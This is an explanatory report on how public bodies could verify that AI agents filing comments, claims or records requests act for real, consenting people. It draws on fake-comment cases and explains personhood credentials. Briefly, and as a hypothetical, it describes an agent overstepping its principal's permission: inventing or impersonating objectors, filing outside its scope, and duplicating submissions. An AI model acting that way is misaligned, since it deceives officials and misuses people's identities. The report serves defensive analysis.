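# Credentials for AI Agents That Act for Citizens in Public Processes

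## Public processes, delegate agents and sockpuppets

A public process is a procedure in which members of the public may address or petition a public body. Examples include commenting on a proposed regulation, speaking at an open council meeting, requesting government records, claiming a benefit, objecting to a building plan and filing papers in court. People now use AI agents, meaning language models that can also use tools such as a web browser or an email account, to write these submissions and sometimes to send them. The agency, court or website that gets a submission (the receiving body) then has to work out whether the person named on it exists and agreed to it. Credentials for AI agents are digital records that would let the receiving body check both points, as well as what the person allowed the agent to do.

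In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outsiders attributed a recent surge in demand to AI use. The cases include courts, benefit offices, planning consultations and records requests. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The cases don't establish how much of the increase AI caused, because some of the filing volumes began to climb before ChatGPT came out in 2022 and the paper only included surges that somebody had already blamed on AI. In almost all cases, people had a model write the text and then filed it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues saw no clear sign yet of agents using government websites on their own, though they note that filings through short structured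 forms may look the same whether a person or an agent fills them in.

### What happens to a submission

Public bodies use the submissions they receive in different ways. In US federal rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites "data, views, or arguments" and must consider what arrives. Courts also expect the agency to show that it considered and answered any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies and advises on agency procedure. Formally, comments are treated as arguments rather than votes, so one comment that finds a real error obliges the agency to respond, and ten thousand copies of it add nothing to that obligation.

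Agencies therefore use software to group copies of the same comment. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Biden, described a tool that reduced 300,000 comments on one proposal to 30,000 distinct ones. An AI model that rewords every letter would presumably make such grouping harder. The number of comments may not sway officials anyway, and the Administrative Conference expressly declined to say what weight, if any, it should carry.

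Some evidence suggests that the arguments do matter. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments to 44 US agencies and traced them through to the final rules. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, agreed in part with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Of the comments on provisions added after the proposal, 26% supplied wording that went straight into the final rule. These figures are rough because language models did the matching and labelling, and people who rechecked 70 of the wording labels upheld 80% of them.

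A records request calls for a simpler kind of answer. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, any person, including a corporation, may request records regardless of citizenship. The agency typically has 20 working days to respond, according to the Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Basics for New Federal Employees*. It searches for the records, removes what the law exempts and releases the rest. A hundred identical requests should produce the same records as one but take more staff time.

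Benefit claims and court filings end in a decision about somebody's rights. A benefit office decides whether a particular claimant, given their income and health, gets the money, and a court decides whether a particular defendant owes a debt, so each filing matters individually. Schmitz and colleagues think such services are the most exposed to a flood of AI-assisted filings, because people gain from a successful filing and because difficult paperwork used to keep many of them away.

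Planning objections and open meetings are harder to classify. A planning authority is supposed to weigh reasons, such as lost daylight or extra traffic, and an objection from the house next door may deserve more weight than the same objection from someone in another city. But elected members also notice a full room or a full inbox, and treat it as a sign of how many people care. Petitions that need a fixed number of signatures to succeed are at the far end, because officials only count the signatures and the quality of the argument is irrelevant.

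### Acting for a person, and pretending to

An agent's principal is the person it acts for. A delegate agent is an AI agent that acts for a real, consenting principal within limits the principal has set. Its operator, the company or person that runs it, may be someone else. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper about agents that work inside people's online accounts, describes the agent's authority as "derivative". On this view, the agent has no right of its own to enter an account, and the only issue is whether users may have a machine do what they may do by hand. The same reasoning applies fairly well to public bodies. An agent that files a disability claim has no claim of its own, and can have no more power over the claim than the claimant gave it.

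It is less clear how closely the principal must supervise the agent. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a publicly deployed platform on which agents start from their principals' views and deliberate with one another when the principals cannot take part. A principal has agreed to be represented but may not have seen a given sentence before the agent contributes it. Someone who reads a draft comment and then sends it has consented to much more of the content.

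A sockpuppet is a false participant, either an invented person or a real person whose name somebody uses without consent. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for invented people and calls the taking of a real person's likeness impersonation. The broader sense is more convenient for a receiving body, since in both cases the supposed participant is not participating. The difference still matters for detection, because only a real person can complain and disown a letter sent in their name. The paper also describes an agent that discloses that it is an AI but claims to act for a user who does not exist, which a rule requiring bots to identify themselves as bots would not catch.

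It is easy to run together two things here, who wrote a submission and who authorized it. They vary independently:

| | Authorized by the person named | Not authorized by the person named |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written** | A member of an advocacy group sends the group's standard letter under her own name. | Campaign staff write a letter and put a resident's name on it without asking him. |
| **AI-written** | A newcomer to rulemaking has a chatbot draft his comment, reads it and files it. | A firm has a model write a different letter for every name on a list it bought, and files them all. |

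The group's standard letter is an example of a mass comment campaign, in which many people submit identical or similar comments. Such campaigns are lawful when the people consent, though they can be tedious to process. Revesz gave the newcomer with the chatbot as an example of how the technology might help. The UK takes a similar approach to records requests. In *Freedom of information FOI and artificial intelligence*, the Information Commissioner's Office tells public authorities that using AI to write a request, even generating the whole text from a prompt, is like using any other technology. The authority must respond if the request meets the ordinary legal requirements.

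Public comments can be filed in people's names without their consent whether or not AI is used. Before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, a broadband industry group paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments. The firms it hired were supposed to recruit supporters but fabricated responses under real consumers' names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Today's kind of chatbot did not exist then. In a recent dispute over emails to Southern California's air regulator, the campaign firm denies having used AI, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Even if the denial is true, it does not show that the people named agreed.

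Authorship is still relevant. The Administrative Conference thought that computer-generated comments would probably have limited informational value, or at least a different value, and questioned whether they come from "interested persons" as the statute requires. Spangher and colleagues asked language models for feedback on proposed rules and found that only 18–30% of it matched what real commenters had raised. The models wrote in generalities, with few citations and no lived experience, and they agreed least with labor unions. These findings are a good reason to worry about the public record if everybody lets a model decide what to say, but they don't justify treating an AI-drafted comment as fraudulent, because no real person in the experiment supplied facts or approved the result. Officials can also discount a thin comment without knowing who wrote it.

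### Four things a receiving body may want to know

Behind the single worry that a submission might be "fake" there are four separate questions:

- Does a real person stand behind the submission?
- Did that person consent to it?
- Does this particular act fall within what the person consented to?
- Does the body count this person only once?

Suppose a woman asks an agent to object to a block of flats on the plot next door. If the agent also sends an objection from a neighbor it has made up, there is no real person behind the second letter. If it uses the name of the man across the road, he is real but never consented. If it objects to a different development, or withdraws her original objection in return for a concession, she is real and did consent to something, but the act is outside the scope of her permission, meaning the actions, recipients, number of uses and period it covers. If the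 agent sends her objection five times in different wordings, each letter, taken alone, might come from a real person and be within her permission, but the total number of objections would still be wrong.

Consent is hard to check after the fact. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, an estimated 5% to 30% said they had not made the comment. At eight of the ten agencies, most comments had no email address, so the survey could not reach the people who submitted them.

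Not every process needs all four answers, and some need hardly any. If an engineer points out that a proposed emissions test gives false readings in cold weather, the agency can check this itself, and her name adds little. US law likewise requires agencies to consider the substance of a comment and not the identity of the commenter, and it doesn't oblige them to collect or verify names. GAO found earlier that all the agencies it selected accept anonymous comments in practice. Identity matters more when a comment relies on who its author is. "I have worked in this mine for twenty years" is evidence only if it is true of the author, and the Administrative Conference identifies claims of personal knowledge as a case where false attribution is particularly harmful.

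An official who reports that 60% of residents opposed a scheme needs to know that those residents were real, that they agreed with the responses sent in their names and that none was counted twice, but does not strictly need to know who they were. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials for roughly this situation. The holder proves that she is a real person and uses a different pseudonym with each service, so the service can detect a second attempt without learning her name.

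Identity requirements for records requests depend on the statute. In the US, a corporation may file a request, so the requester need not be human. In the UK, a freedom of information request must include the requester's real name, and an obvious pseudonym makes it technically invalid. The ICO's *Consideration of the applicant's identity or motives* explains that the separate rules for environmental information do not require a real name. An anonymous email could therefore be a valid request for information about river pollution but not about a council's spending on consultants.

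A benefit claim needs the most checks. The office has to know which real person is claiming, because entitlement depends on that person's circumstances and the money has to reach the right account. It also has to know that the claimant agreed, that the agent is allowed to take the specific action (such as reporting a change of income or redirecting payments), and that there is no duplicate claim. Court filings need comparable checks, since a judgment binds the parties and one of them could lose a house through an unauthorized settlement. Imposing the benefit office's checks on the engineer with the emissions test would be a mistake, because she might not bother and the agency would lose her correction.

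### Identity, permission and signatures

Most of the technical terms come from computer security, where some familiar words have narrower meanings. The definitions below follow the *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency.

Identity proofing means collecting and checking evidence, such as a passport, to establish that a person is who they claim to be. Authentication usually comes afterwards and happens repeatedly, with the user proving control of something already tied to an account, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. Without proofing, authentication shows only that the same account holder has come back, not who that person is. If a man gives his agent his password, the website authenticates the agent as the man and cannot distinguish the agent from him or from a thief.

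Authorization concerns what somebody may do. NIST uses "authorize" to mean deciding to grant access, which a computer system typically does automatically. Delegation also involves permission from the principal to the agent. A benefit office may allow a claimant to change her address online even though she has never allowed an agent to change it for her. A delegation token, a signed and machine-readable record of the principal's permission, would let the office check that the claimant had given it.

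The signature on such a record is computed from the document and a private key, a very large number that the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key, which she can share freely, can test whether the signature is valid. The test fails if even one word of the document has changed, so a valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact text. The signature does not hide the text. NIST notes that it also does not protect against replay, in which someone copies a signed comment and sends it again. The copy will still pass the test, so the receiving body has to detect duplicates another way, for example by giving each submission a number that works only once.

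Somebody has to vouch for the link between a key and a person, or between a person and a fact about them. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the web's main standards for digital credentials, divides this work among an issuer, a holder and a verifier. For example, a university (the issuer) signs a statement that Pat is a graduate. Pat (the holder) keeps it, perhaps in a wallet app, and presents it to an employer, whose system (the verifier) checks the signature and whether the credential is still valid.

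In a planning dispute, the issuer might be a county registry, the holder a resident and the verifier the planning authority. The resident would not have to hand over her full address. NIST gives the example of a credential that states only that someone is "currently residing in this district", which is all the authority needs if it only wants to separate local objections from distant ones. Checking the credential establishes that the registry made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The planning authority still has to judge for itself whether the registry was careful.

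## Submissions made in real people's names without consent

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. The industry campaign described above accounted for 8.5 million of them. Another 7.7 million came from one 19-year-old college student, who supported the rules and used software to file comments under invented names.

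Three of the marketing firms that the industry campaign had hired agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million in penalties in 2021, and three more agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and did not penalize them. The FCC probably could not have worked this out by reading the comments. The investigators could demand the firms' business records, which a receiving body usually can't do.

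Two years later Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed that a language model could write the comments. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019) describes how Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on old comments about Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people on low incomes. Idaho was then asking the federal government for permission to add work requirements to its Medicaid program. Weiss submitted 1,001 machine-written comments through the official website, more than half of the 1,810 it received, then told the agency and withdrew them. People who tried to tell the machine-written comments from the human ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. GPT-2 was weak by present standards, so an official trying to tell them apart today would probably do no better.

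### The South Coast air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would have set manufacturers a target of 30% electric sales by 2027, rising to 90% by 2036, and charged them a fee for each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board rejected them by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

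Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with a handful for most items on its agenda. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

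Staff became suspicious after comparing the wording and metadata of the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Takemura adds that several emails came from the same CiviClick address but carried different people's names. These oddities are weaker evidence of missing consent than they look, because a platform that sends letters for consenting residents might well use one address for all of them, and people sometimes sign badly written letters.

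The district's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 of the people named (Planning Magazine rounds this to 175) to ask whether they had submitted a comment or authorized anyone else to send one. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three said they knew nothing about theirs. A spokesperson told Takemura that five replies were too few to draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

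CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that the firm had used its own database to contact more than half a million people in the region, and that this had generated the 20,000 messages. He later denied that the firm had used AI in this campaign, though it sells AI tools for personalizing messages. Klink said the campaign had made it easy for residents to "voice their concerns directly to board members". Neither account explains why three people had never heard of the letters sent in their names.

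It's also unclear how much the emails affected the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but Klink is a consultant and has good reason to say so. The board was also under other pressure and might have voted the same way without the emails. The local US Attorney had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules by Klink's count, and about 250 people joined the meeting to speak for or against them.

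### Why three denials out of five do not give a rate

Three out of five is 60%, and 60% of 20,000 would be 12,000 forged letters. Nobody should use that number.

Even if the five people who replied were a random sample of everyone named, five is too few to estimate the forgery rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, three denials out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. In a batch of 20,000 letters, that is roughly 3,000 to 19,000 forgeries.

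However, 167 of the 172 people contacted did not answer, so those who replied were not a random sample. If all 167 had agreed to their letters, the forgery rate among the people contacted would be 3 in 172, or 1.7%. If none of them had, it would be 170 in 172, or 98.8%. This range can't be narrowed without some information about why people didn't answer.

The replies could overstate or understate the share of forged letters. Someone who finds a forged letter in their name may be angry and write back at once, while someone who did send the letter may see nothing to discuss, so denials would be over-represented. For example, if only 17 of the 172 letters were forged, replies from 3 of those 17 people and 2 of the other 155 would produce the district's result. But a forger may attach a dead or invented email address, so the inquiry never reaches anyone who could deny sending the letter. If 155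 letters were forged, replies from 3 of those 155 people and 2 of the other 17 would give the same result. Forgery rates of about 10% and 90% therefore both fit the data, and neither requires a very unusual pattern of replies.

If staff contacted the people whose letters looked most suspicious, even 172 replies would be weak evidence about the other 20,000 letters.

Someone who denies sending a letter may have forgotten it, or may have clicked through a web form without noticing that it would send one. A confirmation can mislead too, because whoever controls the email address on the letter will answer, and that could be the forger. The district's check established only that three people said they had no knowledge of letters that a public body had on file as theirs, but that is still serious.

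### The Bay Area and North Carolina

A similar dispute followed at the San Francisco Bay Area's air district, which was deciding how to carry out its own rule phasing out gas water heaters. The Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports the San Francisco Chronicle's findings. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, campaigned for the rule and is therefore a party to the dispute. By the Sierra Club's account, the Common Sense Coalition, backed by a business association called the Bay Area Council, used a platform called Speak4 to email the district's board members. A watchdog organization obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and the Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of them used people's names without their consent. One resident, Anthony Clewis, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

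Ten out of 85 is about 12%, but this figure has a different problem from the South Coast one. It is a minimum for those 85 emails, since some of the other 75 people may also have been unaware of their letters, and it isn't an estimate for any other emails. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, goes further, writing that concerned locals did not write or send dozens of the letters, at least 85 of which came from the software company. But people may have agreed to letters sent through the company's software, and the Chronicle's confirmed count was ten.

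Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The payment is poor evidence about who funded the emails, because the Chronicle had already reported on them by March. The Council's spokesman, Rufus Jeffris, did not answer questions about what the money was for, but issued a statement defending the Council's preference for incentives over mandates.

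Twenty-two state and local elected officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). (An "astroturf" campaign is a paid campaign made to look spontaneous.) In the Bay Area, the emails did not stop the rule. Staff recommended a year's delay in the spring, and on November 4, 2026 the board voted to go ahead from January 2028, with some flexibility for low-income households. Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) credits the result partly to its own mass comment campaign, which it says included 9,394 petition signatures and 1,262 personalized messages. Nobody has alleged forgery in that campaign, but board members have no easier way to verify its names than the ones from Speak4.

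The North Carolina case is smaller, and the firms involved said more about it. In July 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County began receiving emails supporting an expansion of the Transco gas pipeline, owned by Williams. One commissioner, Dan Besse, counted between 1,000 and 1,500 messages. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that Besse grew suspicious when he opened one from an address beginning with "sexdemon". Two commissioners wrote back to some of the supposed senders, who said they had not sent the emails. "They didn't know who Transco was," the board's chair, Don Martin, told a Williams employee at a public meeting.

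Williams disputed that the emails were fake. A company representative told Soraghan that residents had gone to a web page, completed the steps and sent the messages themselves, with a chance to check the draft first. The representative added that some might have forgotten doing so. But Mike Atchie, the employee at the meeting, told the commissioners that Williams had asked outside "groups" to contact them. He apologized for the volume and said that senders had to opt in. When Besse asked whether they had opted in to this particular message, Atchie answered that they did so "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". CiviClick had delivered these emails too, and Clevinger called it "a conduit" whose software another firm had used on behalf of Williams.

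If Atchie was right, some of the senders may have signed up at some point to support energy projects in general, and a campaign may have then turned that into support for 24 miles of new pipe near Winston-Salem. These people would not be forgery victims, but they would not have agreed to the letter either. This gives an innocent-sounding explanation for a denial, and a commissioner who has only the email and the denial cannot tell whether it is true. A later section covers careless and paid consent.

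Despite the campaign, the four Republican and three Democratic commissioners voted unanimously for a resolution asking federal officials to refuse the permit unless Williams resolved the commissioners' safety and environmental concerns. Besse said the sloppy emails had not caused the outcome but had not helped.

### Surges that officials blame on AI

These cases are easy to confuse with the broader trend of public bodies receiving more and longer submissions because AI has made them easy to write. The dataset from Schmitz and colleagues is the widest survey of that trend, but the conclusions it can support depend on how they built it.

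The study covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and public participation. For each combination, a language model with web search proposed services that AI-driven demand might be affecting, producing 2,288 candidates. After a quick human review, 2,210 went on to a cycle in which one model searched for evidence and another criticized the result. A researcher then checked every case that the second model recommended keeping or dropping. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement by the government or a reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. Fewer than one in 20 candidates (84) met all three conditions, and the third ruled out the most.

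In 87% of the 84 cases, the mechanism was the ease of generating text. Submissions became longer or more complicated in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, with both happening in half. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of cases, mostly with small measures. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, for example to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 14 they made submitting harder, as when Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy policy. In 13 they changed the service slightly, such as by adding a way to check that a case number is genuine. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether any of these measures worked.

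None of this shows that AI caused the surges, partly because the dataset includes only surges that somebody had already blamed on AI. The search also did not collect comparison cases, where people had the same AI tools but demand stayed flat. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and benefit cuts or a rise in evictions could produce a similar curve. The agreement of many officials in different countries is some evidence, but they read the same news as everybody else, and a flood of chatbot letters is a more comfortable explanation for a backlog than a staff shortage.

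The dataset also provides little information about consent. Schmitz and colleagues judged that most of their cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, with a few organized campaigns and some individual fraud. When a German claimant files a 300-page complaint with a chatbot's help, the court has more work to do, but the complaint is clearly the claimant's own.

### What an AI-text detector can tell an agency

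An agency can't rely on AI-detection software to catch forged comments, because the software estimates whether a machine wrote the text, not whether the person named agreed to submit it. It looks for statistical traces, such as whether each word is one a language model would be likely to produce. Even a perfect detector would have passed any of the FCC forgeries that people had written. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI in the South Coast campaign, it would have passed those emails too, including the three that the people named knew nothing about.

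Detectors have also made many mistakes. OpenAI reported that the detector it released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers on seven detectors, which labelled an average of 61% of the essays as AI-written. Both results are more than three years old, and detectors and models have changed since. An agency would need to test a current detector on the kinds of comments it receives, including short ones and ones by people writing in a second language.

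But suppose an agency has a much better detector than those, one that catches 90% of AI-written text and wrongly flags only 1% of human writing. The agency receives 10,000 comments, 9,000 sent with the named person's consent and 1,000 sent without it. A third of the people who consented had a chatbot write their draft. The forgers used AI for 400 comments and a template written by campaign staff for the other 600. These numbers are invented, but many others would give similar results.

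| | Comments | Flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorized, AI-written** | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| **Authorized, human-written** | 6,000 | 60 |
| **Forged, AI-written** | 400 | 360 |
| **Forged, human-written** | 600 | 6 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 3,126 |

If the agency discards every comment the detector flags, it loses 3,126 comments, and 2,760 of them (88%) are from people who meant to send them. It also keeps 634 of the 1,000 forgeries. Of those 2,760 comments, only 60 were written by a person and wrongly flagged as machine-written. The other 2,700 were machine-written, but the agency was wrong to treat that as a sign of forgery.

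A better detector would make this worse. A perfect detector would flag all 3,000 of the authorized AI-written comments and none of the 600 forged letters that people wrote, so the agency would lose 3,000 genuine comments to remove 400 AI-written forgeries. The policy only makes sense if very few honest commenters use AI, and that becomes less likely every year.

California legislators have considered detection tools for this purpose. The June 2026 version of a bill described in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) would let agencies use the tools that state law requires large AI developers to offer. The committee's own summary of that law creates a difficulty, because it describes tools that recognize audio, images or video from the developer's own system. Public comments are mostly text. Even if a developer extended its tool to text, the tool would not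 be designed to recognize a letter from a competitor's model. (The bill's legal effect on who may comment belongs to the section on agencies.)

Detection software might still help officials sort submissions. If 5,000 letters share an unusual sentence structure and arrive within an hour, an official has good reason to check where they came from. The official would then contact some of the people named as senders.

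### Asking the people named

Contacting a sample of the people named as senders has a big advantage over reading their letters, because they generally know whether they agreed to the submission. The question in the South Coast inquiry was sensible because it covered both writing a letter and authorizing someone else to send it. A resident whose agent had filed her comment could truthfully have answered yes. A detector of AI-written text would have flagged the same comment without showing whether she had agreed to it.

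The inquiry failed because too few people replied, and enlarging it would have cost little. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many people answer. If 100 randomly chosen people answered and 10 denied their letters, the plausible range for the forgery rate would be about 5% to 18%, whether the agency had received 20,000 letters or 2 million. Fewer answers are needed to detect whether any letters were forged. If 5% were, 60 random answers would include at least one denial about 95% of the time.

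Getting those answers is difficult. An agency could choose names at random rather than by suspicion, attach the letter so that people can see what they are confirming, and follow up with those who don't respond by phone or post, which would not depend on the email address that came with the letter. Counting undeliverable messages separately from unanswered ones would also help, because an address that never worked is a reason to doubt the letter. GAO's earlier survey of commenters shows that such a check can produce usable figures, at least for comments that include an email address.

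Another approach is to publish the names so people can look themselves up, as the website *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* does for the South Coast comments. The site may well turn up more victims, each of whom could give evidence to an investigator. It cannot show what share of the comments were filed without consent, because the people who search are mostly those who already suspect something, and nobody knows how many others searched and recognized their own letter. The site's warning that some comments may have been fabricated on behalf of fossil fuel interests could also influence what visitors remember.

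Even a well-run sample gives the agency only an estimate of the forgery rate for the whole batch and identifies forged letters only among those it checked. If the rate is 10%, probably about 2,000 of 20,000 letters are forged, but the agency can't separate them from the letters of people who did write in without contacting everybody.

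## Proving that a real person stands behind a submission

An agency that wants to know whether a real person is behind each letter, rather than assess the batch as a whole, needs evidence that arrives with the letter. That evidence could come from a government, a scheme that certifies that people are real, or an organization that already knows the person. The next section covers the separate record of what the person has allowed an agent to do.

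### Government digital identity

Governments are the obvious issuers because they already keep registers of people. Every European Union member state must offer a free digital identity wallet, an app that stores official credentials, by the end of December 2026. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) explains how people could use the wallet to prove that they are real people. The state issues the main credential, a signed set of identity data that must be unique to one person within that state. The person installs the wallet, obtains the credential and approves requests to show it.

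The receiving body learns what it asks for and the person agrees to share. A benefit office would ask for a name and date of birth, but an agency collecting comments could ask for neither. The wallet would then send only the signed credential and a proof that the phone holds the matching key. A European Commission discussion paper accepts that this would be enough to indicate a human being, provided something limits repeat use.

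Leaving out the name does not make the person anonymous. The signed credential looks the same each time, so two agencies that compare their records can tell that the same person wrote to both. States can prevent this by issuing batches of single-use copies, but a state that keeps a record of who received which copies could still help an agency identify the person.

The wallet also has to supply a separate pseudonym for each body that asks. At present a user can delete one pseudonym and get another, and a person with two wallets has two, so an agency could not use pseudonyms to count people. Any body that wants to query wallets must register, under rules that apply from December 24, 2026, and a village council might not bother to. If an agency accepted only this credential, a state could also silence someone by revoking it.

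Porcelli proposes using a registered issuer as a go-between, to keep the state credential away from websites. The person shows the credential to the issuer once and gets back a limited number of tokens. The issuer signs these "blind", meaning that it cannot see the tokens and would not recognize one later, like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. A website's operator then learns only that somebody has used a valid token. This works better for reading a web page than for filing a comment, because two tokens from the same person look unrelated. Porcelli acknowledges that comments and votes also need a way for the site to recognize a visitor without knowing their name.

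### Personhood credentials

Personhood credentials are meant to prove that a real person stands behind a submission. Adler and colleagues introduced the term in 2024, but the underlying ideas are older. Cryptographers first proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s, and blockchain developers already used the term "proof of personhood" for systems that stop one participant from posing as many. Those systems often served a particular cryptocurrency and scanned people's bodies. The 2024 paper described a more general credential that any trusted institution could issue, with or without biometrics. It required that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to link a person's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

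To enroll, a person gives the issuer evidence that is hard to get in quantity, such as a passport, a tax number or an iris scan. The issuer checks that nobody has used this evidence before. The person's phone then creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys. The issuer can record that a passport number has been used without recording which key went with it. When the person files a comment, the phone proves that it holds the secret key for one of the listed public keys without revealing which one.

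The agency learns that the filer holds a valid credential and, if it asks, whether that credential has already been used on this docket (the numbered file of comments on a proposal). It does not learn the filer's name, so it cannot tell whether a campaign worker with a genuine credential has signed a comment with a resident's name. But she could do this only once per docket without showing up as a repeat filer, so a campaign like the one in Southern California would have needed about 20,000 credentials, either stolen or used with their holders' cooperation, for its 20,000 emails.

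Credentials can be lost, stolen or lent to others. Adler and colleagues therefore want issuers to re-check holders periodically or make credentials expire quickly. An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no link between people and keys cannot tell which key to cancel when somebody loses a phone. A short expiry period is a reasonable compromise, because the lost credential soon stops working without the issuer having to cancel it.

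A dishonest issuer is a bigger problem because it could add keys for people who do not exist. The agency never sees names, so it could not spot the fake people by looking for odd ones. Outside auditors would have to inspect how the issuer enrolls people.

### A different code for each docket

The agency still needs a way to recognize a repeat filer. A process-specific pseudonym is a code that the person's phone computes from two inputs:

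**code = H(secret, docket number)**

H is a one-way function. It is easy to compute and always gives the same output for the same inputs, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret from the output. Changing the docket number changes the whole code.

Suppose Ana keeps bees and uses two agents, a general assistant and one supplied by her beekeepers' association. Neither has any record of what the other does. Both file comments on a proposed pesticide rule, docket 2026-114, and the assistant later files one about a wind farm, docket 2026-207. Her phone supplies the codes (invented here, and much shorter than real ones):

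| Filed by | Docket | Code |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 2026-114 | 7c1f |
| Association's agent | 2026-114 | 7c1f |
| General assistant | 2026-207 | e05a |

Staff on the pesticide docket see the same code twice, so they know that both comments come from one source. They can read both, since the second may contain a new argument, but they count one commenter. Nothing about the code e05a connects it to the code 7c1f. Without the commenter's secret, the two agencies and the issuer could not test whether the codes belong to the same person, even if they combined all their records.

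This only works if the secret is long and random. If the phone used a nine-digit tax number, there would be only a billion possibilities, and anyone with an ordinary computer could calculate the code for each one and identify Ana by finding the match. The secret also has to be the one she enrolled with, or she could invent a new one for every comment. Her phone therefore sends a proof with the code, showing that the same secret produced the code and belongs to a key on the issuer's list.

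The input combined with the secret in the formula also matters. Adler and colleagues describe a pseudonym for each service. On a website that hosts dockets for many agencies, a single code for the whole service would link everything Ana had ever filed there. Using the docket number avoids this, as long as her phone checks that the number is correct. Otherwise, a dishonest website could request a code for the same made-up docket every time. Porcelli finds the opposite problem in a draft protocol for web browsers, where the code depends on the time period but not the site. Such a code either identifies a visitor across sites or restricts them to one site per period.

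The codes cannot hide what Ana reveals in other ways. For example, anyone can connect her two comments if both come from the same email address or mention her forty hives outside Fresno.

### Checking age or residence without a name

The proofs in the last two sections are zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true without giving them any other information. The cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a simple version in 1989 that needs only school arithmetic.

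Say that Ana's secret is 6. Her public key is the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. Anyone could find the 6 by trial and error here, but with numbers hundreds of digits long nobody knows a practical way to do it. She proves that she knows the secret as follows:

1. Ana picks a random number, say 3, and keeps it to herself. She sends the agency the remainder of 5³, which is 10.
2. The agency sends back a random challenge, say 4.
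3. Ana replies with 3 + 4 × 6 = 27.
4. The agency checks that 5²⁷ and 10 × 8⁴ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 20, so it accepts.

The agency cannot work out the 6 from the 27 because it does not know the random 3. An impostor who guessed the challenge in advance could prepare a reply that passes, but real systems choose from so many challenges that a guess is almost never right. In practice, the phone derives the challenge from a one-way function, so the whole proof fits in one message.

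A proof of age or residence works the same way but covers a longer statement. Suppose a county registry has signed a credential containing Ana's name, birth date and address. Her phone generates a proof that it holds an unexpired credential with the registry's valid signature, that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago and that the address is inside the planning district. The agency checks the proof against the registry's public key and sees neither the birth date nor the street. If Ana changed the birth date before generating the proof, the check would fail.

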